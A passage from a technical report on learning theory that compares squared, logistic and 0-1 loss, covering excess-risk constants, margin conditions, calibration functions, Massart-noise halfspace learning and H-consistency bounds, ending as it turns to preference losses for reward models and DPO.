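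Z = ln( p*(Y) / p_f(Y) ),

and its mean is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, use this identity as their starting point.

Averaging e^(−Z) over people's answers cancels p* and leaves the sum of the model's own probabilities, which is 1. So E[e^(−Z)] = 1, and adding e^(−Z) − 1 inside the mean changes nothing:

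E[Z] = E[ e^(−Z) − 1 + Z ].

The quantity in brackets is never negative, unlike Z. The ratio of z² to e^(−z) − 1 + z increases with z. When both scores lie between −b and b, Z is at most b, because the losses at the two ends of that range differ by exactly b. The ratio is therefore largest at b, and

E[Z²] ≤ B·E[Z], with B = b²/(e^(−b) − 1 + b) ≤ 2 + b.

The identity E[e^(−Z)] = 1 is the central condition of the previous section with θ = 1. It holds on every question, whether people split evenly or nearly agree. As with squared loss, the argument requires the class to contain the truth, but the class need not be convex.

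| Score cap b | Largest probability a model can give | Variance constant B, well specified | Curvature constant A | Published 4e^(2b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 10.2 | 29.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.5 | 19.0 | 218 |
| 3 | 95% | 4.4 | 44.3 | 1,614 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6.2 | 301 | 88,106 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 11.1 | 44,057 | 1.9 billion |

B really does grow with b. If people split 73–27 (log-odds of 1), a model with a score of −5 has a mean excess loss of 3.08 and a mean squared excess loss of 16.6. The ratio of the second to the first is 5.4, close to the bound of 6.2 for b = 5.

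B governs how quickly a learner's logistic loss approaches the best possible. In the calculation with Bernstein's inequality for one bad model, with δ = 0.05 and b = 5, the excess-loss condition starts to improve on the guarantee without it at about 15 answers if B = 6.2. That point moves to about 27,000 answers if A = 301 is used instead, and to about 2.3 billion with the published constant. Substituting A for B therefore overstates how many answers a well-specified learner needs before the condition helps.

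A determines how tightly a near-optimal loss bounds the error in the scores themselves. Suppose b = 5 and a model's logistic loss is within 0.001 of the best. With A = 301, the mean squared error of its scores is at most 0.30, a typical error of about 0.55. The published constant gives a bound of 88, which barely restricts the error, since the squared difference between two scores from −5 to 5 is at most 100 anyway. Recovering scores matters most when something else uses their size, as with reward models.

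The two losses have different scales, so their values of B are not comparable, and 4/3 against 6.2 is not a reason to prefer squared loss. Logistic loss can even have the advantage. According to *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026), logarithmic loss on a well-specified class can have "first-order" guarantees, which tighten when the best achievable loss is small, in cases where squared loss does not.

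### When the class does not contain the truth

If the class does not contain the true probabilities, p* no longer cancels, and B is no longer guaranteed to be small. The curvature argument still gives B ≤ A for a convex class, and the exponential constant can then be necessary for prediction too.

The two unanimous questions from the squared-loss example show why. Everyone gives answer 1 to both, but now every model's two scores must add up to −2a, for some a below b. The best model scores both questions −a, so it is confidently wrong on each. The logistic loss is almost a straight line there, so moving the scores to −a + t and −a − t lowers the loss on one question and raises it on the other, each by about t, and the average hardly changes. For small t, the ratio of the mean squared change in loss to the mean change is close to 2e^a. With a near 5, this is about 297, almost the full A =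 301.

Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, used the same flat region to prove a lower bound for learning. Their models are linear in the question's features, with scores between −b and b. Most questions are of one type, which pulls the best model towards being confidently wrong on two rarer types. The two populations in their proof differ only in which of the rarer types is slightly more common, by a relative difference of order ε. A method that learns a model with excess loss below order ε in either population could be used to tell which one the data came from, and that takes at least order b/ε² observations.

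So with two or more features, no learner that returns a linear model can guarantee an excess loss below order √(b/n) until n is of order e^b. With one feature, the rate is n^(−2/3), up to powers of b. For b = 5, e^b is only about 150, so this limit may apply only to small samples. For b = 10, it is about 22,000. These are worst-case results, for populations that Hazan and colleagues chose to make learning as hard as possible.

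Mourtada and Gaïffas describe the effect of misspecification more exactly for large n. Maximum likelihood, which picks the model with the lowest logistic loss on the data, has an expected excess loss of about d/(2n) when a model with d parameters is well specified. When the model is misspecified, an effective dimension replaces d. This dimension measures the variance of the loss's gradient relative to the loss's curvature; the two are equal when the model is well specified. In misspecified logistic regression, the effective dimension can be arbitrarily large.

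The lower bound applies only to proper learners, and an improper learner, which may return a predictor from outside the class, can avoid it. In *Logistic Regression*, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) average the predicted probabilities of all the linear models, giving more weight to those with lower loss so far. The result usually lies outside the class, because an average of several logistic curves is usually not a logistic curve. Their proof uses the fact that e^(−loss) is the probability a model assigned to the observed answer, so the average of e^(−loss) over models is exactly the probability that the averaged prediction assigned to it. The excess loss is of order d·ln(bn)/n, so it depends on b only through a logarithm, whereas for proper learners it depends on e^b. The method runs in polynomial time, but Foster and colleagues do not consider it practical.

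Mourtada and Gaïffas replace the average with two ordinary logistic regressions per prediction. To predict the answer to a new question, their method adds the question to the data with answer 1, fits a model, and records the probability it gives to answer 1. It then does the same with answer 0. The final prediction rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If the invented answer strongly affects the fit, both probabilities are high and the prediction moves towards 1/2. With a penalty on large weights, the expected excess loss is of order (d + b²)/n, whether or not the model is well specified. In general, no proper learner can guarantee better than the smaller of b/√n and d·e^b/n.

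### The opposite margin condition

Some papers on logistic loss assume a "margin condition" that is nearly the reverse of the one in this report. Wang and Yang require

τ ≤ η(x) ≤ 1 − τ for some τ between 0 and 1/2,

which keeps η away from 0 and 1 instead of from 1/2. They cite Tsybakov's 2004 paper for it, although Tsybakov's condition limits close questions and allows unanimous ones. For models near the true log-odds, their constant is 8/(τ(1 − τ)), four times A for scores capped at the log-odds of a 1 − τ majority.

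| Split on every question | Gap h | 0-1 loss constant 1/h | Wang and Yang's τ | Their constant 8/(τ(1 − τ)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 75–25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 43 |
| 95–5 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.05 | 168 |
| 99–1 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 808 |

As people agree more, h improves but τ gets worse. Both assumptions can still hold together. For example, if every question splits people somewhere between 60–40 and 90–10, both hold with h = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. Anyone using a constant from one of these papers needs to check which assumption it belongs to.

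Capping the scores of a well-specified class keeps η away from 0 and 1, whereas a margin condition keeps it away from 1/2. With b = 5, for example, η lies between 0.7% and 99.3%. Recovering the log-odds requires this restriction, because they are infinite where people are unanimous. Prediction does not, because if the models' scores are capped at 5 and η can take any value, the Kullback-Leibler argument still bounds the mean square of the excess loss over the true probabilities by 6.25 times its mean.

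"Margin" has other meanings in this literature. *HSCI* (2026), a paper on causal inference, verifies a "quadratic margin condition" for logistic loss, under which the excess loss grows at least as fast as the squared distance from the true log-odds. Like the bound with A, this is a curvature bound. Mitchell and van de Geer use "margin condition" for any such relation between excess loss and distance, which lets them treat squared loss, 0-1 loss and maximum likelihood together. The "two-dimensional margin condition" in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) restricts the distribution of the features and does not involve people's answers.

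### Near-unanimous answers

The two conditions are opposed because identifying the majority answer and estimating the log-odds are different tasks. Suppose 25 people answer one question and the learner sees only their answers. If the population splits 75–25, the majority among the 25 is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If it splits 99–1, that practically never happens. But the log-odds are harder to estimate for the 99–1 split. All 25 people agree with probability 0.78, and the estimate is then infinite. Even with 1,000 answers, when unanimity is very unlikely, the standard error is about 0.32 for the 99–1 split and 0.07 for the 75–25 split.

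Chardon and colleagues describe the same trade-off in logistic regression with many features. A longer true weight vector, of length R, means more extreme log-odds. This should make the vector's direction, which determines the predicted answers, easier to estimate, but may make its length harder to estimate. If some linear model classifies every answer in the data correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the loss, so no maximum likelihood estimate exists. Strong agreement and a large number of features both make this more likely. Data close to this point produce overconfident probabilities.

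R affects how large n must be for the d/(2n) approximation for well-specified models to hold, although R does not appear in the approximation itself. Chardon and colleagues review earlier finite-sample bounds of order e^(cR)·d/n for fairly general features, where c is a constant, and R³·d/n for normally distributed features, and they improve on the second bound. They also note that some exponential dependence on R is unavoidable if the features are assumed only to have light tails. These results concern maximum likelihood with no cap, so they do not contradict B ≤ 2 + b, which applies to capped scores.

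The number of features can increase the excess loss more than the constant does. If only s of the d features matter, the best possible rate is of order s·ln(ed/s)/n. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that algorithms that treat all directions in feature space alike have an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n, even if they stop training early.

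For a single question, the two-regression method of Mourtada and Gaïffas reduces to Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary answer of each kind to the count. After 25 unanimous answers, maximum likelihood gives the other answer probability zero, so its loss is infinite if the next person disagrees. Laplace's rule gives the unanimous answer probability 26/27, or about 96%, and its expected excess logistic loss after n answers is at most 1/n whatever the true split.

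## From a model's loss to its share of wrong answers

A model trained on squared or logistic loss outputs a probability or a score, but its users often need only an answer. They take answer 1 if the probability is above 1/2 (or the score above 0) and answer 0 otherwise. We call this answer wrong if it differs from the majority answer. The constants in the previous section describe how fast the loss approaches its minimum, not how often the answer is wrong. We can bound the share of wrong answers by measuring the model's average loss on fresh answers, subtracting the part that disagreement makes unavoidable, and dividing the rest by a number that depends on the gap.

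Four quantities appear throughout:

- S is the excess squared loss, E(p − η)², with answers coded 0 and 1.
- L is the excess logistic loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.
- r is the excess 0-1 loss, E[ |m(X)| · 1{model wrong} ].
- w is the share of questions the model answers wrongly.

S, L and r are all measured against the best possible predictor, which knows η(x) for every question. The bounds below fail if S or L is instead the excess over the best model in some class.

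### The calibration function

Take a question with gap θ. A model that answers it wrongly must have some excess loss there, and the calibration function ψ(θ) is the smallest amount possible. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, introduced it as the "ψ-transform". For a convex loss, the expected loss rises as the prediction moves away from the best one, so the cheapest wrong prediction lies right at the boundary between the two answers. Hence

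ψ(θ) = expected loss at the boundary − lowest possible expected loss, for η = (1 + θ)/2.

For squared loss, the boundary p = 1/2 is θ/2 away from η, so the excess is θ²/4. Coding the answers as −1 and 1 makes the excess four times as large, which gives Bartlett and colleagues' form, ψ(θ) = θ².

For logistic loss the boundary is a score of 0, where the loss is ln 2 whatever the person answers. The lowest possible expected loss is the entropy of the split, H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). Subtracting gives

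ψ(θ) = ½[ (1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ) ].

On the Canberra question, ψ(0.5) = 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131, which is the excess loss of a model that answers "Sydney" with a score barely on the wrong side of zero. A model that gives Sydney a probability of 75% has an excess loss of 0.549.

The simpler lower bound ψ(θ) ≥ θ²/2 is often enough. The slope of ψ is half the log-odds, ½ ln((1 + θ)/(1 − θ)), and the second derivative of ψ is 1/(1 − θ²), which is at least 1. Integrating twice gives the bound. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) uses the same argument for a slightly more general loss. At θ = 0.5, the bound is 0.125, while ψ is 0.131.

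*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* writes the logistic function with base-2 logarithms, so its losses are in bits, and 0.01 bits is 0.0069 nats. *Large margin classifiers*, a conference paper by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, lists ψ(θ) = θ for logistic loss. That must be an error, because ψ cannot exceed ln 2, the loss at the boundary.

The method requires ψ(θ) to be positive whenever θ is, a property that Bartlett and colleagues call classification calibration. A convex loss has this property exactly when it is differentiable at a score of 0 and slopes downwards there. They give an example of a strictly convex, decreasing loss that lacks the property because it has a kink at 0. On any question where one answer's share is between one third and two thirds, the best score under that loss is 0, so minimizing the loss does not reveal the majority answer.

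### Without a gap

Each wrongly answered question contributes at least ψ(|m|) to the excess loss. With the simpler bound θ²/2 for logistic loss and θ²/4 for squared loss, this gives

E[ m² · 1{wrong} ] ≤ 2L and E[ m² · 1{wrong} ] ≤ 4S.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the square of r = E[ |m| · 1{wrong} ] is at most E[ m² · 1{wrong} ] times w. Therefore

r² ≤ 2L·w and r² ≤ 4S·w.

Since w is at most 1, we have r ≤ √(2L) and r ≤ 2√S for any population. *Comparison theorems on large-margin learning* (Fan and Xiang, 2019) uses the same step for a family of losses that includes the hinge loss, but immediately replaces w with 1. We keep w because we use it to derive the results with a gap.

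Bartlett and colleagues use the convexity of ψ to get a slightly sharper result, ψ(r) ≤ L, and prove that no better bound of this kind holds for every population. For L = 0.01, both versions give r ≤ 0.141. The worst case is a population in which every question has a gap of about 0.141 and the model's scores are all just on the wrong side of zero. That model gets every question wrong, even though its logistic loss is within 0.01 of the minimum. So without a condition on the gap, a small excess loss limits r but not w.

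### With a gap

With a gap of at least h on every question, w ≤ r/h, as in the section on 0-1 loss. Putting this into r² ≤ 2L·w and cancelling one factor of r gives

r ≤ 2L/h and r ≤ 4S/h.

Dividing by h once more bounds the share of wrong answers by 2L/h² and 4S/h². For logistic loss the exact ψ gives a slightly better result. Every wrong answer costs at least ψ(h), so

w ≤ L/ψ(h).

The square root comes from close questions. A wrong answer on a question with gap θ adds θ to the 0-1 loss but only about θ²/2 to the logistic loss, a ratio of about 2/θ. Without a lower limit on θ, this ratio is unbounded, and r stays bounded only because the share of wrong answers cannot exceed 1. If every gap is at least h, the ratio is at most about 2/h, so the bound on r is proportional to L. The bound on the share of wrong answers, w, has another factor of 1/h because a wrong answer adds 1 to w but only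 |m|, which may be as small as h, to r.

With L = 0.01 and h = 0.5, r is at most 0.04 instead of 0.141, and w is at most 0.01/0.131, or 7.6%. With h = 0.1, ψ(h) is 0.005, so the bound on w is 2.0, which doesn't restrict w. The bound on r is then 0.2, worse than the bound of 0.141 that ignores the gap. In general, 2L/h improves on √(2L) only if h is larger than √(2L), and the bound on w restricts it only if L is smaller than ψ(h).

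| Split at the gap | h | ψ(h), logistic | Most wrong, L = 0.01 | Most wrong, L = 0.001 | h²/4, squared | Most wrong, S = 0.01 | Most wrong, S = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.1 | 0.0050 | no limit | 20% | 0.0025 | no limit | 40% |
| 60–40 | 0.2 | 0.0201 | 50% | 5.0% | 0.0100 | no limit | 10% |
| 75–25 | 0.5 | 0.131 | 7.6% | 0.8% | 0.0625 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 90–10 | 0.8 | 0.368 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.160 | 6.3% | 0.6% |
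| Unanimous | 1 | 0.693 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.250 | 4.0% | 0.4% |

The table does not show that logistic loss gives better guarantees. Pinsker's inequality implies that a model's L is at least twice its S. A model with L = 0.01 therefore has S of at most 0.005, so its squared-loss bound at h = 0.5 is at most 8%, about the same as the logistic bound. Anyone who can compute both bounds can use the smaller.

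These limits cannot be lowered without further assumptions. If every gap is exactly h, a model can match η on most questions and fall just on the wrong side of the boundary on the rest, which brings its share of wrong answers arbitrarily close to L/ψ(h). Real models usually have a lower share because they also incur some loss on questions they answer correctly and are sometimes confidently wrong.

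*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves the slightly sharper version r ≤ h·L/ψ(h), but only for models with L ≤ ψ(h). The argument above works question by question and holds without that restriction.

With more than two answers, the bound L/ψ(h) still holds if h is the gap between the two most common answers and L is the excess logarithmic loss. A model that ranks a wrong answer at least as high as the right one has the smallest excess loss when it gives the two most common answers equal probability and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. For a split of 50% Canberra, 30% Sydney and 20% Melbourne, that excess loss is 0.025, a little more than ψ(0.2) = 0.020.

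### When close questions are rare

Under the graded margin condition, the section on 0-1 loss gave w ≤ C′·r^β, with β = a/(1 + a). Substituting this into r² ≤ 2L·w gives the conversion in one formula:

r ≤ (2C′L)^(1/(2−β)).

With β = 0 and C′ = 1, the formula is the square-root bound, and with β = 1 and C′ = 1/h, it is 2L/h. For squared loss, 4S replaces 2L. Substituting the bound on r into w ≤ C′·r^β then bounds w, the share of wrong answers.

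*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* proves this form for two answers and for more than two. It improves on the constant in Bartlett and colleagues by a factor between 2 and 4, depending on β. Its entry for logistic loss omits the 2 in front of L, so users have to put it back.

In the earlier example with m(x) = x and x spread evenly between 0 and 1, C′ is √2 and β is 1/2, so r ≤ 2L^(2/3). For an excess loss of L = 0.01, this gives r ≤ 0.093 and w ≤ 43%. The worst possible model, which errs on as many of the closest questions as this loss allows, has r = 0.076 and w = 39%. With a gap of 0.5, the same excess loss would allow at most 7.6% wrong answers. It allows five times as many here, though most of these errors are on questions where people are nearly evenly split.

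Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, apply such a conversion to neural networks trained on logistic loss. They allow η to be very irregular. The conversion turns an excess logistic loss of order n^(−1/3) into a rate for r of n^(−(1+a)/(3(2+a))), up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent is 1/6 with no restriction on close questions and 2/9 for a = 1, and it approaches 1/3 as a grows.

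### Why not use a loss without the square root?

For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so r is at most the excess hinge loss even when there is no gap. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites two results by Frongillo and Waggoner that explain the difference. Piecewise linear losses, such as the hinge loss, have a proportional bound if they are calibrated, while convex losses with local curvature and a bounded slope have at best a square-root bound.

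But curvature also gave squared and logistic loss a finite constant B without a gap. With a flatter loss, a given excess loss puts a tighter limit on the excess share of wrong answers, but the excess loss falls more slowly as answers are added. Bartlett and colleagues simulated this with ten features, n between 10 and 10,000 answers, and a family of losses with adjustable curvature near zero. The excess loss fell roughly like 1/n for the more curved losses and roughly like n^(−0.7) for a flatter one, close to the rates their theory predicts.

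Without a gap, neither hinge loss nor logistic loss guarantees that r falls like 1/n. Hinge loss may be learned only at the slower rate, and an excess logistic loss of order 1/n guarantees only that r is of order 1/√n. With a fixed gap, the bound on r is proportional to the excess logistic loss, so r falls like 1/n whenever that excess loss does.

### Estimating the unavoidable loss

A test set gives the model's total loss. To get the excess loss L, we subtract the unavoidable part, which is the average of η(1 − η) for squared loss and of the entropy H(η) for logistic loss. Suppose a model's logistic loss is 0.572 and every question splits 75–25. The unavoidable part is 0.562, which leaves L = 0.010, less than 2% of the total. If the estimate of the unavoidable part is 0.01 too low, the bound on wrong answers at h = 0.5 doubles to 15%. If it is 0.01 too high, the bound drops to zero, even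 though some answers may be wrong.

Repeated answers from independently chosen people make it possible to separate disagreement from the model's own error. With only one answer per question, this requires an assumption about how η varies between questions. Two people disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), so half the rate of disagreement between pairs is an unbiased estimate of the unavoidable squared loss. On Canberra-type questions, pairs disagree 37.5% of the time, so the estimate is 0.1875, as before.

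With k answers to a question, of which a share ȳ are answer 1, the two steps combine into an unbiased estimate of (p − η)²:

(p − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(k − 1).

The model must not have been trained on these answers. If it gives a probability of 0.6 and four of five people choose answer 1, the squared difference is 0.04. The estimate subtracts another 0.04 for the difference expected from chance, which leaves 0. Estimates for single questions are very noisy and can be negative, so only their average is useful. For a nearly perfect model and 1,000 questions that split 75–25, with five answers each, S has a standard error of about 0.002. At h = 0.5 the bound multiplies S by 16, so this standard error corresponds to about 3 percentage points of wrong answers.

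Logistic loss is harder, because no unbiased estimate of the entropy exists for a fixed number of answers. Inserting the observed share ȳ into H underestimates the entropy on average. The bias is about 1/(2k) unless people are nearly unanimous. With five answers to a 75–25 question, the average estimate is 0.442 instead of 0.562, an error twelve times as large as the L in the example. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 50 answers per question. The error is conservative, since it makes L look larger than it is.

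Smoothing the shares can reverse the error. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, has three to six votes on each of 1,200 items and turns j positive votes out of k into the probability (j + 1)/(k + 2). This is reasonable for the study's purpose of giving less weight to disputed items, but it can overestimate entropy. With five answers, the estimate averages 0.583 for a 75–25 question and is 0.410 for a unanimous one, whose true entropy is 0. Subtracting such overestimates makes L too small, and the bound may then be false.

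With only a few answers per question, it is therefore better to convert a logistic model's scores to probabilities and use the squared-loss bound. This is valid because a score above 0 and a probability above 1/2 give the same answer, whatever loss the model was trained on.

r can also be estimated without the conversion, because it is the model's 0-1 error rate minus the lowest achievable one, and then w ≤ r/h. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest achievable error by averaging min(η, 1 − η) over questions, which is unbiased if the answer probabilities are exact. With shares from a few answers, the estimate is too low on average, 0.223 instead of 0.25 for five answers to a 75–25 question. Probabilities from other sources can make it too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025)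 shows a case where the estimate was higher than the test error of an existing image classifier. Apart from sampling error, no model can beat the true minimum, so comparing the estimate with the error of the best available model is an easy check.

The loss of the best available model cannot replace the unavoidable loss in calculating L, because L would then be zero for that model however many questions it answered wrongly. If no model in the class can represent η, even the lowest-loss model has a loss above the unavoidable loss, and the bounds hold only if L includes this gap.

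## Why the lowest-loss model can still choose wrongly

The bounds in the previous section depend on a model's excess loss over the best possible predictor, but training can only bring a model close to the best one in its own class. That class may lack the true answer probabilities even if it contains a rule that gives the majority answer to every question. The model in the class with the lowest squared or logistic loss can then be a different rule, which gets some questions wrong no matter how many human answers are used for training.

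### Three types of question

Suppose each question has two features, and the model's score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no intercept. The model gives answer 1 if s is positive. For squared loss, its probability for answer 1 is (1 + s)/2, so the ideal score is the signed gap m. There are three types of question, and answer 1 is the majority answer to each.

| Features | Share of questions | Split of answers | Signed gap m | Score with weights (1, 0) | Least-squares score | Logistic score |
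|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 50% | 60–40 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| (0.1, 1) | 25% | 95–5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| (0.1, −1) | 25% | 60–40 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.68 |

The margin condition holds with h = 0.2, and the weights (1, 0) answer every type correctly. To find the least-squares weights, note that E[x₁x₂] = 0, so each weight can be calculated separately:

w₁ = E[x₁m]/E[x₁²] = 0.1275/0.505 ≈ 0.25 and w₂ = E[x₂m]/E[x₂²] = 0.175/0.5 = 0.35.

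The third type's score is 0.025 − 0.35, which is negative, so the model answers it wrongly. For logistic loss, the average of (σ(s) − η)·x must be zero for each feature. For the second feature, this means the probabilities for the second and third types must differ by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Solving both equations numerically gives weights of about (0.52, 0.73). The model then assigns answer 1 a probability of 34% on the third type, although 60% of people give that answer.

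The model gets the third type wrong because the noise is uneven, with much stronger agreement on the second type than on the third. Raising w₂ brings the model closer to 95% on the second type and takes it further from 60% on the third, but the first effect is larger. If people split 60–40 on the second type as well, the two effects cancel, w₂ is 0 under both losses, and every answer is correct. Least squares gets the third type wrong once agreement on the second exceeds about 62%, and stronger agreement makes the failure worse.

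More data does not help. If we limit the scores to between −1 and 1, the class is convex, so the excess-loss condition for squared loss holds with B = 4, which guarantees that the learner's loss approaches the lowest in the class at the fast 1/n rate. But the lowest-loss model is wrong on a quarter of questions, and every model that answers all three types correctly has a squared loss at least 0.013 higher. With 100 answers, least squares gets the third type right in only about 1% of samples, and with more answers it does so even less often.

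Minimizing 0-1 loss over the same class would find a correct rule, because the correct rule disagrees with 31.25% of individual answers and the wrong one with 36.25%. It would also do so at a fast rate, since B = 1/h = 5. However, 0-1 loss is not convex, and no efficient method is known for minimizing it over linear rules in general.

### Convex losses and linear rules

Several general results show that the failure in the example also occurs with other losses. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) studies linear rules with no assumption about the noise. In its construction, a small share of questions lie far from the boundary and have answers opposite to those of the best linear rule. All the other questions lie very close to the boundary and have answers that match the rule. For any convex loss, the lowest-loss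 model can then be wrong on almost every question, because the few distant questions dominate the loss. Everyone agrees on each question here, so h = 1, but no linear rule gives all the majority answers.

Keeping questions away from the boundary limits how often the lowest-loss model is wrong. Suppose that feature vectors have length at most 1, and that some rule with weights of length 1 gives the recorded answer with a score of at least ρ in size, except on a share ν of answers. The score margin ρ is a property of the rule, not of the people. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the lowest hinge-loss model is wrong on at most ν(1 + 1/ρ) of answers, and that no convex loss can guarantee less than half of this, up to a cap of 1/2. With ν = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the upper bound is 11% and the lower bound is 5.5%. Their lower bound also grows like 1/ρ for logistic loss, but like 1/ρ² for squared losses.

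The three-type example belongs to a more favourable setting, where the margin condition holds and some linear rule gives every majority answer. Computer scientists call this learning halfspaces with Massart noise. In *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015) proved that hinge loss can fail even here, with questions spread uniformly over a disc. For every scaling of the loss and every h below 1, they construct a population in which the learner's excess 0-1 loss stays above a positive level. They take a rival line at a small angle to the correct one and add noise both where the two rules disagree and where questions lie closer to the rival line. The hinge loss on a minority answer grows with the question's distance from a rule's boundary, so this noise raises the correct rule's loss more than the rival's.

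The averaging algorithm multiplies each feature vector by the recorded answer, coded −1 or 1, and uses the mean as its weights. Suppose the correct answer is the sign of x₁, and people disagree only where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. In that region, the share of people giving the correct answer exceeds the share giving the wrong one by h. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the learned rule is off by an angle of arctan((1 − h)/(1 + h)). For h = 0.5, that is about 18 degrees, and the rule is wrong on about 10% of questions. Least squares gives the same rule, because its weights on such data are proportional to the same average.

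Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved a stronger failure for every decreasing convex loss, with weights of length at most 1. Write q = (1 − h)/2 for the largest share of people who may give the minority answer. For any sufficiently small score margin ρ, some population leaves the lowest-loss rule wrong on a share

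min( q/(8ρ), 1/2 )

of questions. With q = 10%, that is 25% for ρ = 0.05 and 50% for ρ = 0.025, which is no better than guessing. The limit on the weights matters, since for some losses the population in the proof has no noise at all and the limit alone causes the failure. By contrast, if every question has the same gap and there is a score margin, a suitable convex loss does find the correct rule, because the expected effect of the noise is known in advance.

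### What efficient algorithms achieve

The same paper gives the first efficient algorithm for this problem that works for any distribution of questions. It minimizes a convex loss whose average on a question is (e(x) − λ)·|s(x)|, where e(x) is the chance that the rule's answer differs from a random person's. The correct rule has e(x) ≤ q everywhere, so its loss is negative if λ is slightly above q. The rule with the lowest loss must then also have negative loss, so it disagrees with less than a share λ of answers among questions where |s(x)| exceeds some threshold. The algorithm keeps that rule's answers to those questions and repeats the procedure on the rest. In a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε and the number of features, it produces a list of linear rules that together have an error rate of at most q + ε on individual answers.

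This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of finding the majority answers. In the three-type example, q is 40%, so the guarantee does not rule out the wrong least-squares rule, which has an error rate of 36.25%. Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that no other convex loss can bring the error below order q in this scheme.

The obstacle appears to be computation, since a number of answers polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough to identify a near-optimal rule if computing time is unlimited. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below order q, even when the best linear rule errs on a tiny share of answers. The proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of lattice cryptography, is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms. *A Near-optimal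 Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) gives a more efficient algorithm for when there is a score margin. Its benchmark is the noise-free case, where the classical Perceptron algorithm needs on the order of 1/(ρ²ε) answers.

The hardness result concerns the worst distribution of questions, and better-behaved distributions permit more:

- Awasthi and colleagues reach any desired excess 0-1 loss in polynomial time when questions are uniform over a ball. Their method minimizes hinge loss repeatedly in ever narrower bands around the current boundary. The proof requires fewer than two minority answers per million, so it establishes a principle more than a usable method.
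- Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, cover a broad family that includes log-concave distributions, such as the normal. They use a smooth loss that is not convex and prove that any point where its slope is nearly zero gives a rule close to the correct one, so ordinary gradient descent works.
- Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, shows that convex losses can succeed too. If the features for each answer are nearly isotropic and log-concave, and the score margin is at least of order 1/√d, the error on clean data is negligible even when an adversary reverses a constant fraction of the answers.

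So the failures show that a margin condition alone is not enough. They do not show that convex training usually fails.

### Comparing a model with the best in its class

An H-consistency bound is a conversion between losses for a restricted class, which this literature calls H. It compares both losses with the lowest that a model in H can reach. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, which Zhong wrote as a doctoral thesis, develops these bounds in the form

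excess 0-1 loss in H + G₀₁ ≤ Γ( excess training loss in H + G ),

where Γ is an increasing function. G is the minimizability gap for the training loss, and G₀₁ is the same quantity for 0-1 loss:

G is the lowest average loss that any single model in H can reach, minus the average over questions of the lowest loss that models in H can reach on each question separately.

In the three-type example, each type has weights that fit it exactly, but no weights fit all three. G is therefore 0.035 for squared loss and 0.091 for logistic loss, whereas G₀₁ is zero because the weights (1, 0) are right everywhere. Training can reduce the excess loss in H to zero, but G remains. For squared loss, the square-root bound then allows an excess 0-1 loss of up to 2√0.035 ≈ 0.37. The actual value is 0.05, so the bound is true but loose, and it would be false without G.

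As in the previous section, Massart's condition changes Γ from a square root to a multiple of its argument. Zhong states this for the class of all possible predictors, where both minimizability gaps are zero, and *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* extends it to restricted classes. But the bound still includes G. With h = 0.2, the proportional bound in the example is 4 × 0.035/0.2 ≈ 0.70, which is worse than the square-root bound.

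The bounds also depend on the range of scores in the class. For hinge loss and linear models with an intercept of at most c < 1, Γ multiplies its argument by 1/c, so the guarantee disappears as c goes to 0. This happens because a question whose features are all close to zero gets a score of at most about c, whatever the weights. When c is small, a right answer and a wrong one therefore have almost the same loss.

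### Preference losses and the score margin

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) applies this observation to language models trained on people's choices between two replies. Such training usually minimizes logistic loss on the difference between the replies' scores, either to fit a separate reward model or, in direct preference optimization (DPO), to train the language model itself on the comparisons.

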